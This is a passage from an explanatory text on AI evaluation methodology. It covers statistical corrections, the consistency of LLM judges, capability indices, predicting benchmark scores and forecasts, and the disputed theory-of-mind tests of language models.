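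The *Holm correction* misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0013 and 0.02, the tester accepts two differences under Bonferroni and three under Holm, because Holm's third limit is 0.05/38, or 0.00132. Both corrections work even when the tests are related. Neither helps if the firm runs 40 tests and reports only the striking results, because readers then don't know what number to divide by.

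### When a language model does the grading

Testers can't mark a summary or an essay against a fixed answer key, so they often have a language model grade it. In the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a judge model decides whether a candidate model's answer is better than a reference model's. Testers usually use one version of the judge and set its temperature to zero, which should make its verdicts repeatable.

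In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that an AI judge can change its verdict when it grades the same answer again. He had four judges grade the same stored answers from ten models, ten times over. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. About one in eight verdicts changed at least once, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Among the other judges, disagreement on the two benchmarks ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

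These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. No candidate switched between beating the reference model and losing to it, whichever judge graded the answers. But for many neighbouring pairs in the rankings, the results couldn't establish which model was better. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2 were unresolved, and with the other judges, between two and seven were. The main cause was the limited number of prompts. Just as many pairs would have been unresolved if Gemini had been perfectly consistent, so rerunning the judge can't replace adding more prompts.

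Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same judge did. Ayyagari listed 15 results he expected, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may have differed in how they treated the roughly 13% of Arena-Hard answers that a length limit had cut off.

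On MT-Bench, where judges give marks out of ten, the average mark ranged from 7.64 to 9.58 depending on the judge, so a mark means little unless the tester names the judge. Ayyagari, who works at Google and ran all the judges on its cloud service, recommends at least five runs and judges from at least two model families. He did not measure whether the verdicts were right. Haiku was almost perfectly consistent but could still be making the same mistakes each time, and a tester would have to compare its verdicts with those of qualified people to find out.

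### Ways to combine scores

Once each score has a margin of error, the tester has to decide how the scores together bear on the claim.

| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The claim is about total success on a known mix of work | Strong tasks can make up for a complete failure |
| Profile: every score, with its margin | Readers have different needs | It gives no verdict, and a seller can quote the best line |
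| Worst-case rule: every task must meet a threshold | The claim covers each task, or one weak task could do serious harm | The more tasks there are, the lower the worst score will be by luck alone |
| Composite index | The aim is to compare many models that took different tests | It says little about any particular task |

The worst-case rule can considerably understate a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 95% on each of 20 tasks, tested with 100 questions per task, will typically have a lowest score of only 90% or 91%. The rule should therefore compare the threshold with the margin of error around a score, not with the score alone.

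A profile can also include reliability. In a comment on draft American guidelines for benchmark testing, scholars at Princeton University argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. They call their findings preliminary. The argument is still sound, because two models that are both right 90% of the time are not equally useful if one changes its answer whenever someone repeats the question.

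### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares that number to a chess player's rating. A simple average would not work, because hardly any model has been run on all the benchmarks, and a model run only on easy ones would get too high a score.

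Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's expected score is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

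A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the published scores likely. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The program produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports the mean with a 90% interval. Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near zero or 100% reveal little about how weak or strong a model is. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

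The formula reduces a model's capability to one number, so a model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere may get a low ECI, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Two models with the same ECI can also have quite different strengths. A score can shift when Epoch adds results for other models, and it may be too high if a developer published only its best results or tuned the model to the benchmarks. Epoch tries to limit selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, but it has no comparable remedy for tuning.

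A single number is most useful for tracking progress over several years. Individual benchmarks go from nearly impossible to nearly solved too quickly for this, but an index can link old benchmarks to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research paper behind the index, also uses it to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations in progress. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This is some evidence that the index measures more than success on question sets, though any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate.

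*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, argues against measuring capability on a single scale. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the difficult science questions of GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns. The Lab replaced the single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a single scale did.

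Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each model or group of people, so the Lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. People seem to beat the best models on the scale for older tests only because nobody had given those models the tests that define it. The four scales are therefore good evidence that a single number leaves out something important, but weaker evidence that these are the right four. An index is useful for judging whether models in general are improving, but a law firm can't tell from an ECI of 150 whether a model adds up payments correctly.

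### A worked verdict

Suppose a developer claims that its model is right at least 90% of the time on each of five kinds of contract work. The firm draws 400 random questions for each kind, every one about a different contract, and writes down its decision rule before testing. It will calculate a 98% Wilson interval for each task, and then decide as follows:

- The claim is *supported* if all five intervals lie entirely above 90%.
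- It is *refuted* if at least one interval lies entirely below 90%.
- It is *undecided* in every other case.

A 98% interval leaves about a 1% chance of error on each side, so with five tasks, the chance of wrongly refuting a true claim is at most about 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction again. Supporting a claim needs no such correction, because if the claim is false, the model is below 90% on at least one task and would have to pass that task by luck for the claim to be supported.

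The firm then tests three models about which developers have made the same claim. The scores are invented.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a clause | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Compare two clauses | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Summarise a lease | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Spot a missing term | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Add up payments | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Average | 95.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Verdict if the average must exceed 90% | Supported | Supported | Supported |
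| Verdict under the firm's rule | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |

All three models clearly pass when judged by their averages, which have margins of error of about one point. But model B's interval for adding up payments runs from 79% to 88%, which refutes the claim about each kind of work. Its average supports only a weaker claim, about performance on an even mix of the five tasks.

Model C has the highest average, but its interval for payments runs from 87% to 94%, so the claim could be true or false. If its true rate is 91%, the firm would need about 4,900 questions on payments for just a 50% chance of confirming that the rate exceeds 90%. The firm might do better to leave payments out and test the narrower claim on fresh questions. Even a good model can come out undecided. One with a true rate of 95% on all five tasks would do so about 30% of the time, because its score on at least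 one task would be too close to 90%.

These verdicts also depend on the questions being independent. If the firm had asked four questions about each of 100 contracts, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same contract, the design effect would be 1.9. Model A's intervals for its two weakest tasks would then start at 89%, and the claim about it would change from supported to undecided. Model B's interval for payments would still end just below 90%, so the claim about Model B would remain refuted.

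## Testing capabilities that were predicted in advance

People sometimes predict a model's test results because they can't run the test. The model may still be in training, the benchmark may cost too much, or the model may not exist for years. Developers extrapolate from small models to a larger one, researchers estimate a model's missing scores from those it already has, and forecasters predict what models will be able to do by a given date. These predictions rest on different evidence, so a method that works for one may fail for another.

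### From smaller models to a larger one

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its average error at this, the *loss*, falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for this *scaling law*:

*L* = *e* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *e* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. A developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of the other letters that best fit the losses of those models, and uses them to calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

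Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also gives a prediction for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI recorded the prediction before GPT-4's training ended and based it on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, falls with computing power according to a power law. Suppose this quantity halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power. If one model solves a problem on 14% of its attempts, models with 100, 10,000 and a million times the computing power would solve it on 37%, 61% and 78%.

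OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published its prediction for one group. That prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But it had left out the 15 hardest problems. If small models never solve a problem, their results contain no trend to extrapolate. The published prediction is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could foresee improvement on problems that small models sometimes solved, but no evidence that it could foresee entirely new abilities.

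Researchers were already arguing about whether new abilities appear without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, which Kearns recounts, models failed at modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) unless their training used at least about 10^22 calculations, at which point accuracy suddenly began to rise. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

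Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Accuracy on each step | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a question takes ten independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 70% raises its score by less than three points, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 55. On a test of 100 such questions, a model with 50% accuracy per step has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look no better than a model that cannot do a single step. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

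A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. The rise can still matter to users, because someone who needs the right answer to a ten-step calculation gets it far more often when the model gets 99% of steps right than when it gets 90% right. Scoring each step also doesn't make the final score easy to predict. If a larger model is forecast to get 97% of steps right, give or take two points, its final score on ten-step calculations could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

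Later research suggests that these extrapolations often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores change as loss falls. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Some other curve may fit the remaining tasks, so other methods may fail less often, but a developer can't assume that a new task will be one of the predictable ones.

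On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones. The GPT-4 report gives the example of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that careful scoring removes some but not all of these irregularities.

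The same paper describes a more encouraging result from 2025, in which loss corresponded to capability even when researchers changed a model's size and design, as long as they kept the training data the same. A developer can keep the data the same across its own models, but outsiders predicting the capabilities of a rival company's model usually don't know what data it was trained on.

### From benchmarks already run to others

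Using fewer questions makes one benchmark cheaper to run, but a developer would save more by skipping whole benchmarks and predicting their results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces a method for this called BenchPress. It uses only total scores, whereas ADeLe predicts success on individual items from what each item requires.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research collected published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but more than 92% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They merged near-duplicates and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 2,604 of the 11,172 pairs (23.3%).

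They then argue that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all the benchmarks. When they hid some scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of dimensions, two dimensions gave the smallest error. Two dimensions also accounted for 91% to 98% of the variation among models in parts of the table with no missing scores. But those parts are small. One covers 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another covers 13 benchmarks but only six models. In tables this small, two dimensions can explain much of the variation even if the models differ in more than two ways.

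One dimension orders models by overall strength, much like the single number in the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 comes first and Llama 3.2 1B last, and models that rank higher tend to score higher on all 133 benchmarks. The other dimension separates coding and long inputs from competition mathematics and web search. It does not track overall strength, since the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

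BenchPress fills a gap in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Take the model's average over the benchmarks it has taken, and add a correction for this particular pairing of model and benchmark. The correction is *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂, where the *u*s belong to the model and the *v*s to the benchmark. A program adjusts all these numbers until they reproduce the known scores well, with a penalty for large values.
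4. Undo the first two steps to get a percentage.

Suppose a benchmark's converted scores average 0.4, which corresponds to 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model is typically one standard deviation above average. If its *u*s are 0.5 and −1.0 and the benchmark's *v*s are 0.4 and 0.3, the correction is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The model should score 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, or about 75%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 77%.

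Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the errors by hiding part of each model's scores and predicting them from everything else. They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict each model's hidden scores from its known scores and those of five similar models.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | About 10 points |
| The model's overall strength | About 8 points |
| BenchPress | 4.6 points |
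| GPT-5.5, without the names of models and benchmarks | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5.5, with the names | 3.5 points |

BenchPress clearly beats the two simple baselines. Its error of 4.6 points is about as much as a change of harness can cause, and the table mixes scores from many harnesses, so there may be little room for improvement. GPT-5.5's lower error with the names visible is harder to interpret, because the names may have indicated what kind of test each benchmark was, or the model may have reproduced published scores from its training data, which would be contamination.

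### Where BenchPress fails

The median error doesn't show how large the biggest misses are. BenchPress can attach a range to each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time are about 27 points wide. A predicted score of 80% could therefore have a range of about 66% to 94%. That is precise enough to decide which benchmarks to run first, but not to determine whether a model meets a 90% threshold. If a developer keeps only the fifth of predictions that BenchPress rates most reliable, the median error falls to 1.8 points.

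Predictions are worse for weak models, for models unlike any others in the table, and for benchmarks that few models have taken. Predicted rankings are least reliable when models have similar scores. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, but 83.8% of all pairs without a tie. On a typical benchmark, it identified only 72% of the models in the top tenth.

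Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend five benchmarks, including GPQA and ARC-AGI-1, that could be used to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. But they chose the five by trying combinations on the same table of scores they used to measure the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. Both choices make the method look more accurate than it would be on a new model.

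The same scoring rule, which counts known scores as perfect predictions, distorts the test on later models. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, BenchPress received only the scores of older models and a few of the new model's own. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. When ten of them count as errors of zero, the median of all 21 is the smallest of the 11 real errors, and the reported figure is 0.5 points. For the three models with the most scores, which the ten zeros affect least, the median errors were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. The predictions are still useful, but the 2.6-point figure understates their error.

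Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, used a few dimensions to predict missing scores in two other collections. The average errors were 9.6 and 10.5 points, although large misses affect averages more than medians. The researchers then developed a method that also compares what different models wrote in reply to similar questions, which cut the errors to 7.0 and 10.4. It helped more when they had few models and only a fifth of the tasks for each, cutting the errors from 14.4 to 10.8 and from 20.8 to 17.1.

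No method for filling in missing entries seems to be best on every table. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on artificial tables. The network did better than a standard method on two tables of benchmark scores, including an early version of the BenchPress table, and worse on two others.

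All these methods carry a benchmark's faults into their predictions. If most models' scores are inflated because the benchmark leaked, the predicted score for a new model will probably be inflated too, and a tester will have no answers to inspect for signs of a false pass.

### Statistical dimensions and abilities

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues predicted models' scores with a method they called *observational scaling laws*. According to Kearns, they reduced seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models to three numbers, which together accounted for 96.7% of the variation. They used weaker models' results to fit an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to performance on a harder task, then used the curve to predict stronger models' results. This worked better than predicting from model size or computing power, even for some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

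When Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted the method to their own table, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. They acknowledge that the older method suits a different problem, predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

It is tempting to read the three numbers as three capabilities. Kearns objects that the technique behind them, principal component analysis, treats every difference in scores as meaningful, including those due to one test's confusing instructions. *Factor analysis*, which psychologists use to study human abilities, leaves room for such peculiarities. It describes the scores of one test taker as

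*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is the list of scores, *f* contains the test taker's levels on a few hidden *factors*, *L* contains the *loadings*, which are how strongly each test depends on each factor, and *e* is what is left over on each test. A mathematics score might be 0.8 times one factor plus 0.2 times another, plus an error. The program sees only the scores and looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between tests. Researchers then name the factors by looking at which tests load on them.

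Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. With ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and models' scores on that factor rose with their size. Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, treats size as influencing the factors and assumes that task scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its largest factor accounted for only 41% of the shared variation, and the next two accounted for 36% and 14%.

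Kearns presents this as removing a factor that was only a proxy for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably split up the dominant factor. The three largest factors in the full model still rose with size. The model may describe capabilities better than the alternatives, but it does not separate them from size.

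Kearns also tested predictions on each of the 19 tasks, fitting the method to the models with the lowest 80% of scores and testing it on the top 20%. On a transformed scale, the average squared error was 3.56 when predicting from size alone, 1.47 with the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 1.16 with Kearns's. Both methods that used other test scores did much better than size alone. Kearns's method was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

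A dimension can predict scores well without being an ability. Among children between four and twelve, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. One number could summarise most of the variation in both, even though having bigger feet does not help children learn words. Model size may play the same role as age. If so, one dimension would capture its effect even if a separate mechanism handled each task.

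In tests of BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one they were predicting, such as the other mathematics tests, and the error did not clearly change. This is some evidence that predictions of mathematics scores depend mainly on how strong the model is overall and which models it resembles.

The factors are also partly a matter of choice. If two numbers describe a model's ability in mathematics and coding, their sum and difference contain the same information. A researcher could report "mathematics" and "coding", or "general ability" and "a leaning towards mathematics". Both pairs would predict every score equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the table of scores.

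Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. Ruan and colleagues used three and Kearns used five. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two predicted best, but they had few scores for many benchmarks, so a real third dimension might have been too hard to estimate. These methods also miss any ability that all the models have to the same degree, just as theories of human abilities miss any that all people have equally. Finding a small number of dimensions is therefore weak evidence that models have only a few abilities, though it is good evidence that benchmarks overlap.

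### From today's models to future ones

Forecasts about future models often rely on judgement as well as trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

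| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Faster progress in AI would raise every score at once, so the table is closer to one big mistake about the speed of progress than to four separate ones. The experts' figures would imply about a 0.2% chance of all four results only if the results were independent. The table is good evidence that these forecasters were too cautious about AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but it does not show that they would be too cautious about every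 later benchmark.

### What makes a test of a prediction fair

A prediction has to be as specific as any other testable claim, and the forecaster should record it before anyone knows the result. "No model will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026" is not specific enough, because it doesn't name the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored below 90% in one official harness and above it in the other, so the prediction came true or failed depending on which one the forecaster meant. The record should state the test conditions, the deadline and whose measurement counts. OpenAI recorded its coding prediction for GPT-4 in advance, although the company's own statement is the only evidence outsiders have of this.

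Like a reduced set of questions, a prediction also has to be tested on models that were not used to make it. The test of BenchPress on 27 later models partly meets this standard, because the program used only older models each time. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos had chosen the method using the whole table, including those 27. A stricter test would fix the method now and try it on models released later.

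An accurate prediction is impressive only if it beats a simple baseline. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and 55% this year, an expert predicts 60% for next year, and the result is 72%. The expert was off by 12 points. Assuming no change would have given an error of 17 points, and assuming another 15-point gain would have given an error of only two. The expert did better than the first baseline but much worse than the second, so a tester should choose the baselines before seeing the result.

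Forecasts with probabilities also need to be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One surprise isn't enough to show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Checking calibration requires many predictions, preferably about things that don't all depend on the same trend.

Testers can measure calibration and precision together with the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad gold medal, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast scored 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the score penalises both false confidence and forecasts that always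 stay close to 50%.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still too vague to use. In one check of BenchPress, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained almost exactly 80% of them. But a typical range was 32 points wide when only five other models' scores on the benchmark were available, and still 23 points wide with 20. If such a range ran from 75% to 98%, the law firm would still have to run the test to find out whether the model reaches 90%.

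## Two disputed claims: theory of mind and reasoning

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that a language model could work out what another person believes. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason step by step failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. People drew sweeping conclusions about language models' abilities from the first report and about their limits from the second. Other researchers then ran more tests, which changed the conclusions that the original results could support.

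### False beliefs and small alterations

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others know, believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with a story about someone who has a false belief. In one kind, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", which she has never seen before and cannot see inside. To predict that Sam expects chocolate, a reader has to distinguish her belief from the facts. In the other common kind, the Sally-Anne test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another moves it. Children begin to pass such tests around age four.

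Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of these theory-of-mind tasks, although OpenAI had not trained it for them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied that the classic tests and their answers were common in training data. Kosinski had used newly written stories, but their plots followed those of the classic tests.

Within weeks, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, made small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent. In another, a friend Sam trusts has told her that it contains popcorn, and in a third, Sam filled the bag herself. Sam should expect popcorn in all three, but GPT-3.5 still tended to answer "chocolate". Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. He is right if the claim is that a model reliably tracks beliefs, but not if the claim is only that it sometimes does.

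Kosinski made his test stricter before publishing the final version in 2024. Each task now had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Some of GPT-3.5's drop came from the stricter scoring, because a model with an independent 82% chance on each version would pass all eight only about 20% of the time. Still, a model that reliably tracked Sam's beliefs would have passed far more often.

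### A broader battery and the faux pas stories

Both men had tested models only on false beliefs. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a set of tests that also covered irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas, and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on every test except faux pas, which was the only test where LLaMA2 did better than people.

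In one of these stories, a woman has just bought new curtains, and a visiting friend calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The test question is whether the friend knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not include this information. Either it could not infer that the friend didn't know, or it inferred this but would not answer no without proof.

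Strachan and colleagues separated these explanations by asking whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered correctly, so its earlier failures had come from caution. They also rewrote the stories so that the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers to match, but LLaMA2 still answered that the speaker did not know. Because "no" was always the right answer on the original test, LLaMA2 had scored highly through a habit of answering "no".

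GPT-4's faux pas score therefore understated what it could infer, but it accurately reflected how GPT-4 answered ordinary questions, since someone who asked whether the friend knew still got an unhelpful reply.

### Models of 2025

On some tests in another battery from 2023, most language models scored below children aged seven to ten. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave the same tests to newer models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, and a version of Claude with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The models answered nearly all the questions about the Sally-Anne stories correctly, even when asked what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also got full marks on a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs.

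The models lost few marks, and some of those losses are debatable. In one story, a boy cleaning a kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Two models mentioned sarcasm as a possibility but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess.

Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new ones based on his principles. The table shows the share of available marks earned, with half marks for answers that were nearly right or that a model later corrected.

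| Altered story | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading label (8 stories) | 100% | 69% | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| Moved object, and someone tells the character (2) | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moved object, transparent containers (2) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Moved object, on top of a container instead of inside (2) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

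Reasoning clearly helped Claude. Without it, Claude answered that a man who had packed toys into a shoe box and labelled it himself would expect shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning made the models more consistent but did not give them a new ability. Their review of published results for slightly older models also suggests this. Reasoning models had the greatest advantage on FANToM, a benchmark that gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given kind about a conversation.

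The remaining failures are strikingly uniform. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Adu should be able to see the flower when he returns, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. However, four of the five systems got full marks or lost only half a mark across the two stories in which a transparent container has a misleading label, so they could sometimes take account of what a character can see. The models may instead have recognised a familiar plot and given its usual answer.

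The study is small and has no human comparison group. It shows that these models do not always infer beliefs correctly when the telling of a story changes. It does not show that they only match plots, since Claude with reasoning got all ten of the other altered stories right. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) also warns that structured tests may make social reasoning look more robust than it is.

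### Controls from research on animals

Animal psychologists have long dealt with subjects that get the right answer in an unexpected way. In 1904 an official study in Germany concluded that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His trainer did not seem to be cheating, because Hans succeeded even when the trainer was away. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried other controls. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face, and when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping, so removing the trainer had not removed the cues.

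*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* collects other cases. Chimpanzees trained to pick the picture that matched a sample were right over 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose instead of learning to look for a match. In research on whether macaques can judge number, a monkey could have compared the total black area of the dots instead. When the experimenters kept the area equal, the monkey could have used the size of each dot, so they had to vary that too and ended up with seven sets of pictures.

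These controls have close counterparts in tests of theory of mind.

| Simpler explanation | Control with animals | Control with language models |
|---|---|---|
| The subject has memorised the answers | Use new pictures | Write new stories with unfamiliar plots |
| A feature that usually goes with the right answer gives it away | Vary number, area and size separately | Include stories in which a character leaves the room but ends up with a true belief |
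| The subject favours one response | Make each response correct equally often | Include faux pas stories in which the speaker did know |

Under Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule in animal research, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one explains its behaviour. They also call behaviour "functional" when they have not established its cause. For example, adult meerkats give their young injured prey to practise on, which is functionally teaching, whether or not the adults understand what the young know. *Position* similarly suggests calling a model's success on these stories "functional Theory of Mind".

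Controls can also be disputed. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scenes, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original researchers replied in 2015 that the second group's puppet show might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

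Animal researchers are also suspicious of failures. An animal may fail because it is frightened or cannot see the test properly, so a fair test has to suit the subject. The argument over Apple's puzzles was largely about whether they suited the models being tested.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems whose difficulty they could control. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks, partly because models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 one, while people scored higher. The older problems may have leaked into the models' training data.

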